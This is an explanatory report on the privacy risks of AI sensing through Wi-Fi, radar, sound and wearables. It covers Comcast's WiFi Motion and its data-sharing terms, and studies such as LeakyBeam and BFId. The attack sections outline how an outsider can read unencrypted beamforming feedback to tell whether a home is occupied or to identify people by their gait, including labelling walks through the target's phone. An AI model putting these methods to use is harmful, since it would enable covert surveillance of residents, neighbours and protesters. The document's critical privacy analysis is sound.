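# Privacy risks of AI that senses people through Wi-Fi, radar, sound and wearables

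## How a body leaves traces in radio, sound and wearable signals

AI-based sensing infers facts about a person from signals that their body disturbs or gives off. Someone who crosses a room alters the radio waves between a router and a laptop. A rising chest shifts the echo of a radar or a loudspeaker, and blood pulsing under a watch absorbs a little more light. AI models use these changes to work out whether anyone is at home, what they are doing, how fast they breathe and sometimes who they are. Wi-Fi sensing is about fifteen years old. The first public tool for reading the necessary measurements from a commercial chip appeared in 2011, according to *A survey on CSI-based Wi-Fi sensing datasets and models* (Guarino, Carra and colleagues, 2026).

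Much of this work has a medical or domestic purpose, such as monitoring patients without electrodes or noticing that an elderly person has fallen. Radio and sound are convenient for this because people don't have to wear a device, but that also means they can sense everyone in the room, whereas a watch senses only its wearer. *Wi-Fi* (2025), a history of the technology's first twenty-five years, explains that under 802.11bf, the amendment that adds sensing to the Wi-Fi standard, people can be sensed without carrying a device because their bodies reflect and scatter the signal. A visitor, a child or a cleaner can therefore become a bystander, meaning a person sensed by a device that someone else installed or controls.

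### Four kinds of signal

Wi-Fi devices measure the room as part of ordinary communication. A transmitter spreads each packet over many narrow frequencies and begins it with a fixed pattern that every receiver has stored. The receiver compares the received pattern with the stored one to measure how much the room weakened and delayed each frequency. This measurement is called channel state information (CSI). The receiver needs it to correct errors in the data, but it also contains information about the furniture, walls and people in the room. Most researchers still use an Intel card released in 2008 that reports CSI for 30 frequencies, while newer chips can report it for 2,048 per antenna.

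Every Wi-Fi device computes CSI, but the data normally stays inside the chip, and extracting it requires modified firmware. Tom's Hardware reported that fewer than 6% of Wi-Fi devices in use in 2023 supported extraction. For years, this limited access unintentionally protected people's privacy.

Since Wi-Fi 5, routers with several antennas have been able to aim their signal at a particular phone or laptop. The router sends a test packet, and the device measures the channel, compresses the result into a set of angles and sends them back. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) stresses that this report, called beamforming feedback, travels unencrypted, so ordinary hardware nearby can pick it up. It is a poorer measurement than channel state information (CSI). *Path to Diversity* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a technical primer on Wi-Fi sensing, explains that the compression discards signal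 strength and absolute phase, and that reports arrive irregularly, only when network traffic requires them. But the compression also removes much of the hardware noise, so the feedback is steadier than raw CSI.

Radar sensing uses a device built for the purpose. The common indoor type sends a radio tone that rises steadily in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing tone has risen further, and the gap between the two frequencies gives the distance. *Vital Signs Monitoring with mmWave OFDM JCAS System* (Dobosz, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes one such radar, which raises its tone by 70 MHz every microsecond. For a patient 1.7 metres away, the echo takes about 11 billionths of a second to return, and the gap is roughly 0.8 MHz. Repeating the sweep many times a second reveals motion, and comparing the echoes received by several antennas gives direction.

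Sound works in much the same way, with a loudspeaker and microphones in place of antennas. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Using smart speakers to contactlessly monitor heart rhythms*, had a smart speaker emit tones between 18 and 22 kHz, too high for most adults to hear, and recovered the timing of single heartbeats from the echoes. (Microphones can of course also just listen, which is a separate risk.)

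Worn sensors touch the body, so they don't have to separate one person's signal from others in a room. Photoplethysmography (PPG) shines green or infrared light into the skin from the back of a watch and measures how much returns. Each heartbeat shows as a dip because the extra blood absorbs light. Accelerometry continuously records movement along three axes. The wrist devices in *Lifestyle trajectories of boys and girls during the transition to secondary school* took 100 readings a second, or about 26 million numbers per child per day across the three axes. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (Jamieson, Chico and colleagues, 2025) lists what manufacturers derive from these and a few other sensors: heart rate and its variability, breathing rate, blood oxygen, sleep stages, fitness, stress scores and, in some models, blood pressure.

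### One breath at three wavelengths

How much of a body a signal can reveal depends heavily on its wavelength. Take a chest that moves 5 mm towards a device as a person breathes in. The signal travels to the chest and back, so its path shortens by 10 mm. A wave repeats itself once per wavelength, and its phase is the point it has reached in that cycle, from 0 to 360 degrees. The change in phase is therefore

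phase change = 360° × path change ÷ wavelength.

Dobosz and colleagues write the same relation as 4π × displacement ÷ wavelength, in radians. They give an adult's normal chest movement as 1 to 12 mm for breathing and 0.01 to 0.5 mm for a heartbeat, so 5 mm and 0.3 mm are reasonable middle values.

| Signal | Wavelength | Breath (5 mm) | Heartbeat (0.3 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi at 5 GHz | 60 mm | about 60° | about 4° |
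| Sound at 20 kHz | 17 mm | about 210° | about 13° |
| Radar at 60 GHz | 5 mm | about 720° | about 43° |

A breath shifts the phase of the radar signal by two full turns. Since a phase of 370 degrees looks the same as one of 10 degrees, the device has to measure often enough to keep count of the turns. At twenty readings a second, a two-second inhalation gives forty readings about 18 degrees apart, which is easily close enough.

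Phase matters because distance measurements alone are too coarse to show a chest moving. The smallest separation in distance that a radar can resolve is the speed of light divided by twice its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it covers. That is 15 cm for the 1 GHz bandwidth that Dobosz and colleagues used, and nearly a metre for the widest ordinary Wi-Fi channel. Distance helps to tell one person from another, and phase shows how each person's chest moves. The movement measured is that of the skin, because body tissue absorbs so much of the wave that reflections from the heart itself contribute very little.

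The pulse is harder to read than the breath, partly because it moves the chest about seventeen times less. This ratio is the same at every wavelength, so switching from Wi-Fi to radar does not help separate the two. Breathing is also not a perfectly smooth wave, so fifteen breaths a minute produce fainter signals at 30, 45, 60 and 75 cycles a minute, which overlap with the resting heart rate. *A systematic review of non-contact medical IoT systems for physiological biomarker monitoring* (Banik, Ghose and colleagues, 2026) covered 88 studies and found this overlap to be the dominant processing problem. Other body movements interfere too. Shifting in a chair moves the chest by centimetres, and *Motion Cancellation Technique of Vital Signal Detectors Based on Continuous-Wave Radar Technology* describes how such a movement can overload a receiver sensitive enough for heartbeats, so that it detects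 nothing.

A shorter wavelength makes the pulse easier to distinguish from equipment noise. Wi-Fi measurements are especially noisy because the router and laptop run on separate clocks and the receiver adds a random phase to each packet. This hides the heartbeat, which shifts the phase by only 4 degrees. Engineers can cancel the clock error by dividing the reading from one antenna by the reading from its neighbour, since both contain the same error, but this loses the absolute phase. A radar usually sends and receives on a single clock, which avoids most of the problem, and its shorter wavelength also gives it a larger signal.

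Radar is therefore the best placed of the three to read a pulse, though the calculation estimates sensitivity rather than accuracy. The lowest heart-rate error in the review by Banik and colleagues, 0.02 beats per minute, came from a single ultrasound study under controlled conditions. Radar has been tested more widely. Of the 88 studies, 42 used radar, some with moving or partly hidden subjects, while five used sound and five used Wi-Fi, mostly with one person sitting still nearby. The figures in the table also assume that the chest moves straight towards a device that both sends and receives the signal. With a router on one side of the room and a laptop on the other, the same movement changes the signal's path length less, and in some directions not at all.

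A watch can also pick up breathing. Breathing slightly changes the volume of blood in the skin, and *Optical Biosensors* notes that PPG can show this as a slow ripple beneath the pulse. The difficulty is reversed on the wrist, where the heartbeat is clear and the breathing is faint.

### From signal to record

For all four sources, a device measures a signal, an AI model draws an inference from the measurement, and a stored record reaches a recipient. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the technical part of this process into collecting the data, cleaning it, extracting features and making a prediction. What happens after the prediction matters at least as much for privacy.

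Suppose a bedside radar tracks a sleeper whose chest moves 5 mm with each breath. The signal is the echo, and the measurement is its phase, which swings by 720 degrees. Software filters out the static echo of the wall and finds that the swing repeats every four seconds, so the output is 15 breaths a minute. Over a night the device collects thousands of such values and records every turn in bed. A model trained on other sleepers uses this data to infer that the person was asleep at 23:40 and restless after 03:00. The manufacturer's server stores that inference under the owner's account, and from there it may reach a phone app, a relative, a doctor or a company the sleeper has never heard of.

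Some steps don't need AI. The formula above converts phase into chest movement, and a standard frequency analysis finds the breathing rate. Guarino and colleagues call such methods model-based, as opposed to learning-based methods, in which an algorithm finds patterns in labelled examples. Nobody can write down a formula for how a fall, a gesture or a particular person's walk changes the radio paths in a cluttered room. Learning-based methods don't need one, and they allowed the field to move from counting breaths to recognising activities and people. But their inferences depend on the people and rooms in the training data, which is one reason that accuracy in a laboratory is a poor guide to accuracy in an ordinary home.

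### Why "no camera" does not mean "no personal data"

Engineers often present these sensors as the private option. *Practical Wi-Fi-based Motion Recognition Under Variable Traffic Patterns* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) still introduces Wi-Fi sensing as a "privacy-preserving alternative" to cameras. *A Tutorial-cum-Survey on Self-Supervised Learning for Wi-Fi Sensing* (2025) gives the usual reason, that CSI contains no faces or other identifiable visual information. *Smart Speakers* makes a similar case for inaudible sonar, which can filter out all speech.

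These statements correctly describe what the sensor records, and the difference offers some protection, because a stolen file of phase values cannot embarrass anyone at a glance, as a bedroom photograph can. But software can infer sensitive facts from those recordings. In the example above, the radar recorded an angle, and software inferred sleep from it. Once software has inferred a sensitive fact, it hardly matters whether the input was a picture. The system also doesn't need a face to link the fact to a person if the account already includes a name and an address. This is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues' Wi-Fi primer lists locating people, recognising their activities and monitoring their vital signs as uses of Wi-Fi, and in the next sentence calls the technology inherently private. Banik and colleagues found that none of the 88 studies they reviewed explored the privacy concerns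 their systems raise.

Inferred data also differ from recorded data because they can be wrong and because new inferences can be made long after collection. A wrist accelerometer registers movement, not sleep stages, so *Sleep in myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome shows marked night-to-night fluctuation* calls the sleep figures derived from it estimates. A consumer app may show the same kind of estimate without that warning, and whoever receives the record may treat it as fact. Someone who keeps the raw signal can run a better model on it years later and learn things that nobody was looking for when the device collected it. Deleting the raw signal does not remove the conclusions already drawn from it.

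### Who could misuse it

The danger depends on who holds the measurement. The nearest party is whoever controls the device, such as a partner, parent, landlord, employer or shop owner. This person needs no technical skill if the product already displays its inferences. Dobosz and colleagues warn that it is a short step to employers monitoring the stress of staff without their consent, though they do not report a case of this. Julian Todt, quoted by Physics World, gives the example of a café whose Wi-Fi could identify people who regularly walk past.

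The company behind a device may see the output from thousands or millions of homes at once. It chooses what the model infers and how long the results are kept, and it can change both remotely. For example, an internet provider can add motion detection to routers already in place (Comcast's WiFi Motion is the best-known example). Customers have few ways to check what the company does. Jamieson and colleagues point out that most health measures on consumer watches and rings come from proprietary algorithms closed to public scrutiny, and that manufacturers keep adding features through updates.

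The outsider is within radio range but has no account or permission. Han and colleagues describe hidden sensors behind a wall, and a burglar who uses a house's Wi-Fi signals to tell that nobody is home. An outsider who measures CSI captures only the channel between the router and their own receiver. Beamforming feedback reveals more, because one receiver can collect reports from every phone and laptop on the network, each from a different angle. Todt and colleagues used such reports to tell 197 volunteers apart, and *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) treats the feedback itself as a leak. Worn sensors are much less exposed to outsiders. The light a watch uses to measure pulse can't be picked up from next door, so an outsider who wants that data has to go after the phone, the account or the company's server.

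## Detecting presence and movement with home Wi-Fi

The simplest thing Wi-Fi can reveal about a home is whether anyone is moving in it. Software only has to detect a change in the radio paths between two devices, which is much easier than counting breaths. Comcast now offers motion detection to its customers as a free convenience, and security researchers have shown that a stranger outside the house can also detect movement inside.

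### From a known pattern to a motion alert

The first step is to work out the CSI from the fixed pattern of symbols at the start of each packet. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lend Me Your Beam*, write the known symbols as X, the received ones as Y and the effect of the room as H. Leaving out noise, on each frequency

Y = H × X.

The receiver calculates H from X and Y. If a symbol arrives at half its original strength with its phase shifted by 40 degrees, H represents that halving and that 40-degree shift. The receiver calculates one value of H for each combination of receiving antenna, transmitting antenna and frequency. These values form the CSI matrix, which is the output of this first step. A router with four antennas, a laptop with two and a channel with 234 usable frequencies give 4 × 2 × 234 = 1,872 entries per packet.

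These numbers can change even in an empty house. Du, Hua and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* that Wi-Fi devices adjust their transmit power, antennas and amplification as conditions change, which can look like a change in the room. Xiao and colleagues therefore discard any packet whose signal-to-noise ratio is at least ten times lower than that of neighbouring packets, because people rarely cause such an abrupt drop.

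The second step separates the moving paths from the static ones. The signal reaches the receiver directly and by way of walls, furniture and bodies, and H is the sum of all these paths:

H = H(static) + H(moving).

The static part of the signal hardly changes over a few seconds, so software can average the measurements and subtract the average, leaving mostly the effect of movement. This removes most of the effect of furniture, but also of anyone sitting still. If someone nudges the router, every signal path changes at once, and the software registers movement until the average adjusts to the router's new position.

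The third step turns the remainder into a motion score. Xiao and colleagues use the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread, over ten packets, or about one second. They then compare it with a threshold:

threshold = median score + 10 × median absolute deviation.

The threshold is the median score plus ten times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the median. Both are calculated over a long reference period. If the median score in a quiet home is 2 and the typical distance is 0.3, the threshold is 2 + 10 × 0.3 = 5, so a score of 12 counts as movement. The output is yes or no. A high threshold misses small movements, such as a person turning a page, but lowering it means the system also picks up the cat and the neighbours.

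In a fourth step, which simple motion detectors leave out, a neural network names the activity. Its input is a few seconds of CSI arranged as a grid, with frequencies along one side and time along the other. During training it receives many such grids with labels such as "walking", "sitting down" and "falling", and an algorithm adjusts its weights until its outputs match the labels. For a new grid it outputs a probability for each label, perhaps 0.7 for walking, 0.2 for sitting down and 0.1 for falling. A standard network can only choose from its list of labels, so it will classify a child's cartwheel as walking, sitting down or falling. It can also mislabel activities when two people move at once or when it is used in a room it was not trained in.

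### WiFi Motion in Xfinity homes

Comcast, a large American internet provider, began rolling out WiFi Motion on 18 August 2026 as part of a free package called Xfinity Shield. Stan (2026), in *Comcast turns millions of routers into motion detectors*, puts the number of routers involved in the tens of millions. That many routers could run the feature, but far fewer homes may use it, because customers have to switch it on (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

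To set up motion detection with Xfinity, Comcast's broadband brand, a customer opens the Xfinity app, accepts the service agreement and privacy policy, and chooses up to three devices that stay in one place and never go to sleep, such as a television or a printer. Phones, tablets and computers don't qualify because they move. In its FAQ, Xfinity tells customers to picture an oval between the router and each device. Movement inside an oval disturbs the signal and triggers an alert, while movement elsewhere may go unnoticed. Xfinity recommends putting the router in a central, open spot and advises against using a device directly above or below it on another floor.

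Customers can choose between three sensitivity levels, which Xfinity describes on its support page by the size of the movement and the type of home:

| Sensitivity | Movement it may detect | Suggested home |
|---|---|---|
| High | The wave of a hand | Detached house |
| Medium | A person walking through a room | Home that shares a wall, such as a duplex |
| Low | Someone dancing, or several people walking about | Flat that shares several walls |

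The last column is there because Wi-Fi passes through walls, so a neighbour's movements can set off alerts. Comcast treats this as a nuisance for the customer, who can lower the sensitivity but may then miss real movement at home. It is also a privacy problem for the neighbour, who didn't turn the feature on. The alert doesn't show which side of the wall the movement was on, but a customer who knows their own flat is empty could guess.

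Xfinity's optional pet filter removes movement by animals of about 40 pounds (18 kg) or less, but it works only at high sensitivity because it needs as much information as possible. Larger dogs, such as Labradors, can still trigger alerts. A five-year-old weighs roughly 40 pounds, and Xfinity warns that the system can't always tell pets from people, particularly small children. A parent who turns on the filter because of a dog may therefore get no alert when a child gets up at night. The filter affects only notifications and the history, so customers can still see the filtered movement on the live screen.

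The app keeps a feed of past events, which went back seven days in the 2025 version of the FAQ. An alert shows which device sensed the movement but not the exact position, though a customer who knows where the device is can tell roughly where the movement happened. Notifications are off by default while the customer is at home, but the app still lists the events. The account holder can use a week of them to work out roughly when the household gets up, goes out and comes back, and whether somebody was at home on a given afternoon.

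Comcast says that WiFi Motion is not a security service and that it does not guarantee the feature's performance. It gives no rate of missed movements or false alarms in its launch announcement or support pages. One customer wrote in the discussion under TidBITS's *Comcast Turns Wi-Fi Gateways into Motion Detectors* that the feature seemed to work, but he stopped using it because an alert during a holiday would be "enough information to cause concern, but not enough to be useful".

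Comcast is firmer about identity, describing WiFi Motion in its launch announcement as working "without recording video, capturing images or identifying individuals" (Comcast, 2026). There is no reason to doubt this description of the current product. But as TidBITS notes, not identifying people is the company's choice, since researchers have identified people from Wi-Fi signals. And if the account holder lives alone, the record of movement is a record of that person anyway.

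The terms of use drew the most criticism. As far as the law allows, Comcast may give WiFi Motion data to outsiders "without further notice to you". It may do so to help with police investigations and related proceedings, in any dispute that involves Comcast itself, or in response to a court order or subpoena. Because the clause lists investigations separately from court orders, Comcast seems to reserve the right to hand over records without an order where the law permits it. The wording about disputes is even broader and might cover a disagreement over a bill. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the clause in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors* (2026) and called the feature "a great surveillance tool".

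Comcast says it does not monitor the motion or the notifications. That limits what its staff see from day to day, but what the company can disclose depends on what it keeps, and TidBITS reports that it stores the events in its cloud. In *Comcast just turned millions of Xfinity routers into motion sensors*, 9to5Mac found some comfort in the thought that the data won't go to advertisers. The clause doesn't mention advertising, so it neither permits nor rules out sharing the data with them.

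Comcast had offered WiFi Motion as an early-access preview in 2025, and the terms changed little before the launch. The preview worked with two router models, while 9to5Mac counted six on the support page in August 2026. The wording of the disclosure clause did not change. Circuit Magazine found that the 40-pound filter, the warning about children and the advice on shared walls were still in place.

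### What the 802.11bf standard adds

WiFi Motion reportedly runs on proprietary technology from Cognitive Systems, a Wi-Fi sensing company. Products like this have to work around the limits of Wi-Fi, which was designed for communication. Chip makers don't share CSI, devices change their settings without warning, and equipment from different manufacturers has no standard way to take measurements together. Du and colleagues give these as the main reasons for 802.11bf, the sensing amendment to the Wi-Fi standard. The standards body IEEE started the project in September 2020 and published the amendment in 2025.

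Under the amendment, a device can signal that it can sense, request that other devices take part and arrange transmissions specifically for measurement, so a router can take readings without relying on ordinary traffic such as video streaming. In *IEEE 802.11bf*, Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues (2023) describe how the first draft did this in the ordinary Wi-Fi bands at 2.4, 5 and 6 GHz, with one device transmitting and one or more others measuring. In these bands the amendment changes only how devices coordinate, not the radio signal. At 60 GHz, where the shorter wavelength shows finer movements, it also changes the signal.

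Limited access to CSI used to protect people by accident, and the amendment weakens that protection. Its common procedure makes sensing more reliable and lets manufacturers build it into any new router or speaker. This helps fall detectors, but it also means many more people will live with equipment that can sense them.

The amendment appears to contain little to offset this. According to Tom's Hardware, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology researchers who identified people from beamforming feedback say the amendment lacks adequate privacy protections and want safeguards before Wi-Fi sensing becomes widespread. TidBITS cites a blogger, Pascal Piron, who says the working group analysed the privacy concerns, could not agree on what to do and published the standard without any mitigation. TidBITS adds that it can't judge whether this is right. The Karlsruhe criticism carries more weight, though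 the researchers are campaigning for a change.

### Sensing from outside, without a password

Comcast's app does not report movement if a customer leaves WiFi Motion off, but the radio signals still leave the house, and someone outside can analyse them without joining the network.

*Through Wall People Localization Exploiting Radio Windows* (2013) describes an attack that detects when a person crosses the straight line between a transmitter inside a building and a receiver outside. In two real-world settings, a single Wi-Fi receiver detected crossings with 90 to 100% accuracy. With two receivers, accuracy was close to 100%, and the order in which the person crossed the lines showed which way they were walking.

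In *Et Tu Alexa?* (2018), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2020, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues needed only one ordinary smartphone to estimate where a person was indoors. They tested it at 11 sites, including offices and flats. The phone listened to packets from smart speakers, cameras, printers and other devices indoors. Encryption hides what is in a packet but not which device sent it, so the phone could score each device separately. The score was the standard deviation of the signal strength on each frequency over about five seconds, averaged across frequencies. A person disturbs more of a device's radio paths when close to it than when in another room, so the highest-scoring device suggests where the person is. Every additional device makes the location more precise, and Comcast says its average customer now has 36.

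The method could not recognise activities or people, or tell a human from a large animal, and it did not work through thick concrete walls. It also needed movement, so it was likely to miss somebody reading on a sofa.

Xiao and colleagues designed an attack called LeakyBeam to overcome these weaknesses and presented it at the same conference in 2025. The attacker reads unencrypted beamforming feedback, which the victim's own devices have measured indoors, instead of measuring the signal outside. A wall can stop a feedback packet from arriving, but it doesn't distort the measurements in packets that get through. The researchers say over 73% of Wi-Fi devices send this feedback. Reading it takes only an ordinary laptop and free network software.

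The main technical difficulty was again the random phase error in each packet. The feedback doesn't contain H itself. It contains a matrix V, which tells the router how to aim, and the average strength of each data stream, Λ. Xiao and colleagues combined them as

R = V Λ V† ≈ H† H,

where † means swapping rows and columns and reversing every phase. If the random error turns H by 50 degrees, it turns H† by minus 50 degrees, and in the product the two cancel. The attacker can therefore recover the small phase changes without touching any device in the house.

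LeakyBeam then applies the motion threshold described earlier, and if nobody seems to be moving, it searches ten-second stretches for breathing. Breathing concentrates the changes around one frequency, whereas in an empty room they spread over many. The software reports the home as occupied if either test detects a person.

For the main experiment, the team tested eight router models in nine layouts, three in each of three environments, and recruited eight volunteers as victims. They made 54 recordings of 30 seconds each for every combination of router and layout: 18 with nobody present, 18 with a person moving and 18 with a person keeping still. In total, they made 3,888 recordings, or about 32 hours. The volunteers knew that the researchers would try to detect their presence but not how.

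The motion test alone correctly identified 57.9% of the occupied recordings and 99.7% of the empty ones. The person kept still in half of the occupied recordings, so a test for motion alone could hardly have done much better. With the breathing test added, the software correctly identified 82.7% of the occupied recordings and 96.7% of the empty ones. Even if it detected every moving person, it must have detected at least 65% of the still ones. This is a good result from outside a building, but the software still missed 17.3% of the occupied recordings.

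How much that error matters depends on how often somebody is at home. If a house is occupied 70% of the time, a burglar who relies on a single "empty" reading has about a 29% chance of finding somebody there. Out of 1,000 readings, the house is empty for 300, and the software correctly reports about 290 of them. It is occupied for the other 700, and the software wrongly calls about 121 of those empty, so about 121 of the 411 "empty" readings are wrong. On a weekday morning, when the same house might be occupied only 30% of the time, the share of "empty" readings that are wrong falls to about 7%. Repeated readings would help only up to a point, because a person asleep in a distant room may stay undetected all night.

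Xiao and colleagues also ran the *Et Tu Alexa?* method on their own laptop to compare it with LeakyBeam. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for occupied and empty homes. Guessing would score 50%. The older method reached 68.3% right outside the wall but did no better than guessing at five metres. LeakyBeam reached about 88% at 20 metres and failed only at 25, where the laptop no longer received the packets. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Zhu and colleagues, whose method looks only for movement. If half of the occupied recordings again showed a still person, a perfect motion detector would have scored only 75%. But this doesn't explain the drop at five metres, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the wall and the distance. When people walked near the laptop, the older method also raised false alarms in about half of the recordings of empty homes,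 compared with about 7% for LeakyBeam.

LeakyBeam could detect a walking person up to seven metres from the Wi-Fi device, and it detected a seated person at four metres in 86.7% of cases. Accuracy averaged 91.4% across ten types of device and was lowest for a smart speaker, at 80.8%. Leaving the devices idle gives little protection, because seven of the eight routers still received more than four reports a second. The attack assumes that the devices stay in place, so a robot vacuum with its own Wi-Fi connection could make an empty house look occupied.

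These are strong results for a method that needs no training in the victim's home, but the researchers chose the layouts and knew when each room was empty. A real attacker would have to cope with pets, visitors and an unfamiliar floor plan. Neither team reports any criminal use of such a method. But in their 2026 primer, Wang and colleagues still list unencrypted feedback as a vulnerability that lets outsiders detect occupancy and even infer keystrokes.

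An outsider might also be able to tell which room a person is in, as well as whether anyone is home. In a preliminary test, Xiao and colleagues placed one device in each of five rooms of a two-storey building and tracked a person for ten minutes from two metres outside, inferring the room from which device's signal was most disturbed. One person on one walk is very little evidence, and the attacker had to know where each device was. But Zhu and colleagues had already estimated rough device positions from the signals alone, so a determined outsider might not need to know them beforehand.

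## Identifying a person from Wi-Fi signals

The attacks described so far show that somebody is at home. Identification also shows who it is, by comparing new Wi-Fi measurements with earlier recordings of known people. Most experiments test closed-set identification, in which the software chooses among the people in its training data. A system in a shop or a station would need open-set identification, which also detects when someone is not in that data. Closed-set accuracy is now very high in laboratories, even with more than 150 people, but the few open-set results are much weaker.

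### Why a walk is personal

A moving body changes the frequency of the waves that bounce off it (the Doppler effect). The change is

frequency shift = rate of change of path length ÷ wavelength.

*XGait* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 27 people walking through a laboratory, a home and a meeting room, using Wi-Fi with a wavelength of about 5.6 cm. If someone walks straight towards a device at 1.2 metres a second, the signal's path to them and back shortens by 2.4 metres a second, which shifts its frequency by about 42 Hz. A foot shifts the frequency by about 85 Hz while swinging forward at twice that speed, and not at all while resting on the floor. On a chart of frequency against time, the torso appears as a strong, steady line, with the faster rhythm of the limbs around it. Pace, stride and limb movement differ between people and are fairly stable from one walk to the next.

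Build matters too, because a large body blocks and reflects more of the signal than a small one. When Xu and colleagues combined Wi-Fi with sound, their software recognised seven of the 19 people in the home more than 90% of the time, and these seven had distinctive combinations of height, weight and sex. But build can't be the whole explanation, because the software rarely confused four people of the same sex and similar build with one another, and it recognised one of them 98% of the time.

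*WhoFi* (Avola, Emam and colleagues, 2025) argues that the signal also passes through bones and organs, which distort it differently in each person. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it separately from the effects of gait and clothing. Todt and colleagues say they don't know exactly how gait affects beamforming feedback.

### The BFId experiment

Todt and colleagues built BFId to test whether beamforming feedback alone can identify people, which nobody had tried. Only one of the 24 earlier CSI studies they list had tried to identify more than 50 people. In November 2024 they recorded 197 volunteers from a student panel. Technical failures left usable feedback from 161 and usable CSI from 170.

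Each volunteer walked back and forth through the Wi-Fi signals 20 times at a normal pace, then 10 times each while wearing a backpack, carrying a crate of bottles, passing through a turnstile, and walking fast. Receivers in four positions captured each walk. One signal ran alongside the walking path, one crossed it at hip height, one crossed it from an antenna 2.1 metres up, and one went to a receiver in a neighbouring room.

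A normal walk produced about 40 beamforming reports over four seconds. Each report contained 740 angles, ten for each of 74 parts of the channel, to which the researchers added the time since the previous report. They fed the reports one at a time into a simple recurrent network, which updates a running summary with each one. After the last report, further layers turned the summary into 161 probabilities, one for each person.

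The model is trained in the same way as for recognising activities, except that the labels are people. For each test walk, the model picks the person with the highest probability. The researchers' only signal processing was to put the numbers on a common scale, because they wanted to know what an attacker without radio expertise could do.

The table shows the results for different combinations of training and test walks. Guessing would be right about 0.6% of the time.

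| Training walks | Test walks | Accuracy from feedback | Accuracy from CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of normal walks | The other 20% | 99.5% | 82.4% |
| 20% of normal walks | The other 80% | Over 90% | 28% |
| Normal | With a backpack or crate | Still reliable | 50–60% |
| Normal | Fast or through a turnstile | Slightly lower | About 10% |
| Normal, signal alongside the path | Normal, the other three positions | Below 5% | Below 5% |

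The 99.5% corresponds to about six mistakes in 1,260 test walks. Todt and colleagues had expected CSI, the fuller measurement, to do slightly better. They suggest that compression helped by removing noise, and that the feedback described the channel in more detail, with 740 numbers per reading against 212 for CSI. The gap doesn't prove that CSI contains less information about identity, because an older method designed for CSI beat their simple network on the same CSI recordings.

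BFId outputs a list of probabilities, not a picture of the person, although Todt spoke more loosely of creating "images from different perspectives" in an interview with Dumé (2025) for *Is your WiFi spying on you?*. Other software can estimate a body's outline from the same kind of feedback. In *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) located the body's joints to within 8.6 cm on average, using two Wi-Fi links with specially rearranged antennas. Estimating a pose is a different task from identifying a person, which a system can do without reconstructing what their body looks like.

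### How far the 99.5% can be trusted

Todt and colleagues recorded each volunteer in one session of up to an hour, then divided that person's walks at random between training and testing. People presumably wore the same shoes and clothes throughout, so the result doesn't show that BFId could recognise them a week later. The researchers list long-term robustness as an open question.

The researchers checked whether the network had learned to recognise the session instead of the person, for example from a chair that someone had moved. Before the volunteers' sessions, they recorded the empty room for 45 seconds. If the network relied on traces of the session, it should have matched an empty-room recording to the person who came just before or just after. The right person was among its top two guesses 2.34% of the time, not far above the 1.2% expected by chance.

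This is good evidence that the network did not use the room to identify people. A second visit would provide stronger evidence, because this check can't detect whether the network relies on someone's shoes. A recording without a walk is also very different from the training data, so the network might fail on it even if session traces had helped it identify people from the real walks. Xu and colleagues recorded six people on several days over a week, in whatever they were wearing. Recognition worsened much more with Wi-Fi than with sound, which they attribute to the way different fabrics absorb and scatter radio waves.

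In BFId, Todt and colleagues asked volunteers not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. This could have raised or lowered accuracy, because it made leg movement easier to detect but also made the volunteers more alike. Their average age was 23, with a standard deviation of about three years, so the experiment provides little evidence about children or elderly people.

The researchers also tuned the network traffic to trigger as many reports as possible, about ten a second. An ordinary home might produce fewer. This limitation seems less serious, because accuracy fell only slightly when they removed reports and retrained the model. In the LeakyBeam experiment, even idle routers usually kept receiving reports.

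The position of the equipment matters far more. Dumé reports that BFId worked "regardless of the recording angle", but this is true only if the network was trained on recordings from that angle. When the researchers trained it on the signal alongside the path and tested it on the others, accuracy fell below 5%. The best mismatched result was just over 25%, between two antennas at the same spot but different heights. An attacker could therefore lose the ability to recognise people when the owner moves a laptop to another table. (New rooms cause similar failures.)

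Volunteers also walked through the signals one at a time, and identifying people in a group is much harder. In *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification*, Custance, Khan and Parkinson (2026) used cheap Wi-Fi sensors to record ten people, with one to ten of them in the room at a time. They tried six methods for separating the mixed signals, and accuracy ranged from 39 to 56%. Because all six methods did poorly, the researchers blame the sensors more than the software. Better equipment with more antennas might be more accurate, so the finding applies to cheap devices, not to Wi-Fi in general.

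An attacker also needs recordings labelled with people's names. Todt and colleagues suggest that the target's own phone could supply the name. On ordinary days, the phone's network address shows who is walking past, so the attacker can use those recordings to train the model. The model could then recognise the target by their walk even if they leave the phone at home before a protest, as civil rights organisations often advise. The attacker might not need many examples, since about eight walks per person were enough for over 90% accuracy in the experiment.

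Other researchers can request the recordings, which the team deposited in encrypted form as *Dataset to BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2026). The team restricted access partly because future software might extract information from them that nobody can extract today.

### Matching signatures instead of names

BFId's network has one output per person, so adding someone new means retraining it. WhoFi works differently. Its network turns each recording into a signature, a list of numbers scaled so that its total length is 1. To compare two signatures, the software multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results. With only two numbers each, the signatures (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score

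0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96,

which is close to the maximum of 1. The signatures (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.

During training, the network receives two recordings from each of eight people, split into two groups with one recording per person, and turns each recording into a signature. The algorithm compares every signature in one group with every signature in the other, then adjusts the network's weights to raise the eight scores for pairs from the same person and lower the other 56. In principle, such a system could add a newcomer by storing a single signature, without retraining. It could also re-identify an unknown person, without their name, by linking two of their visits.

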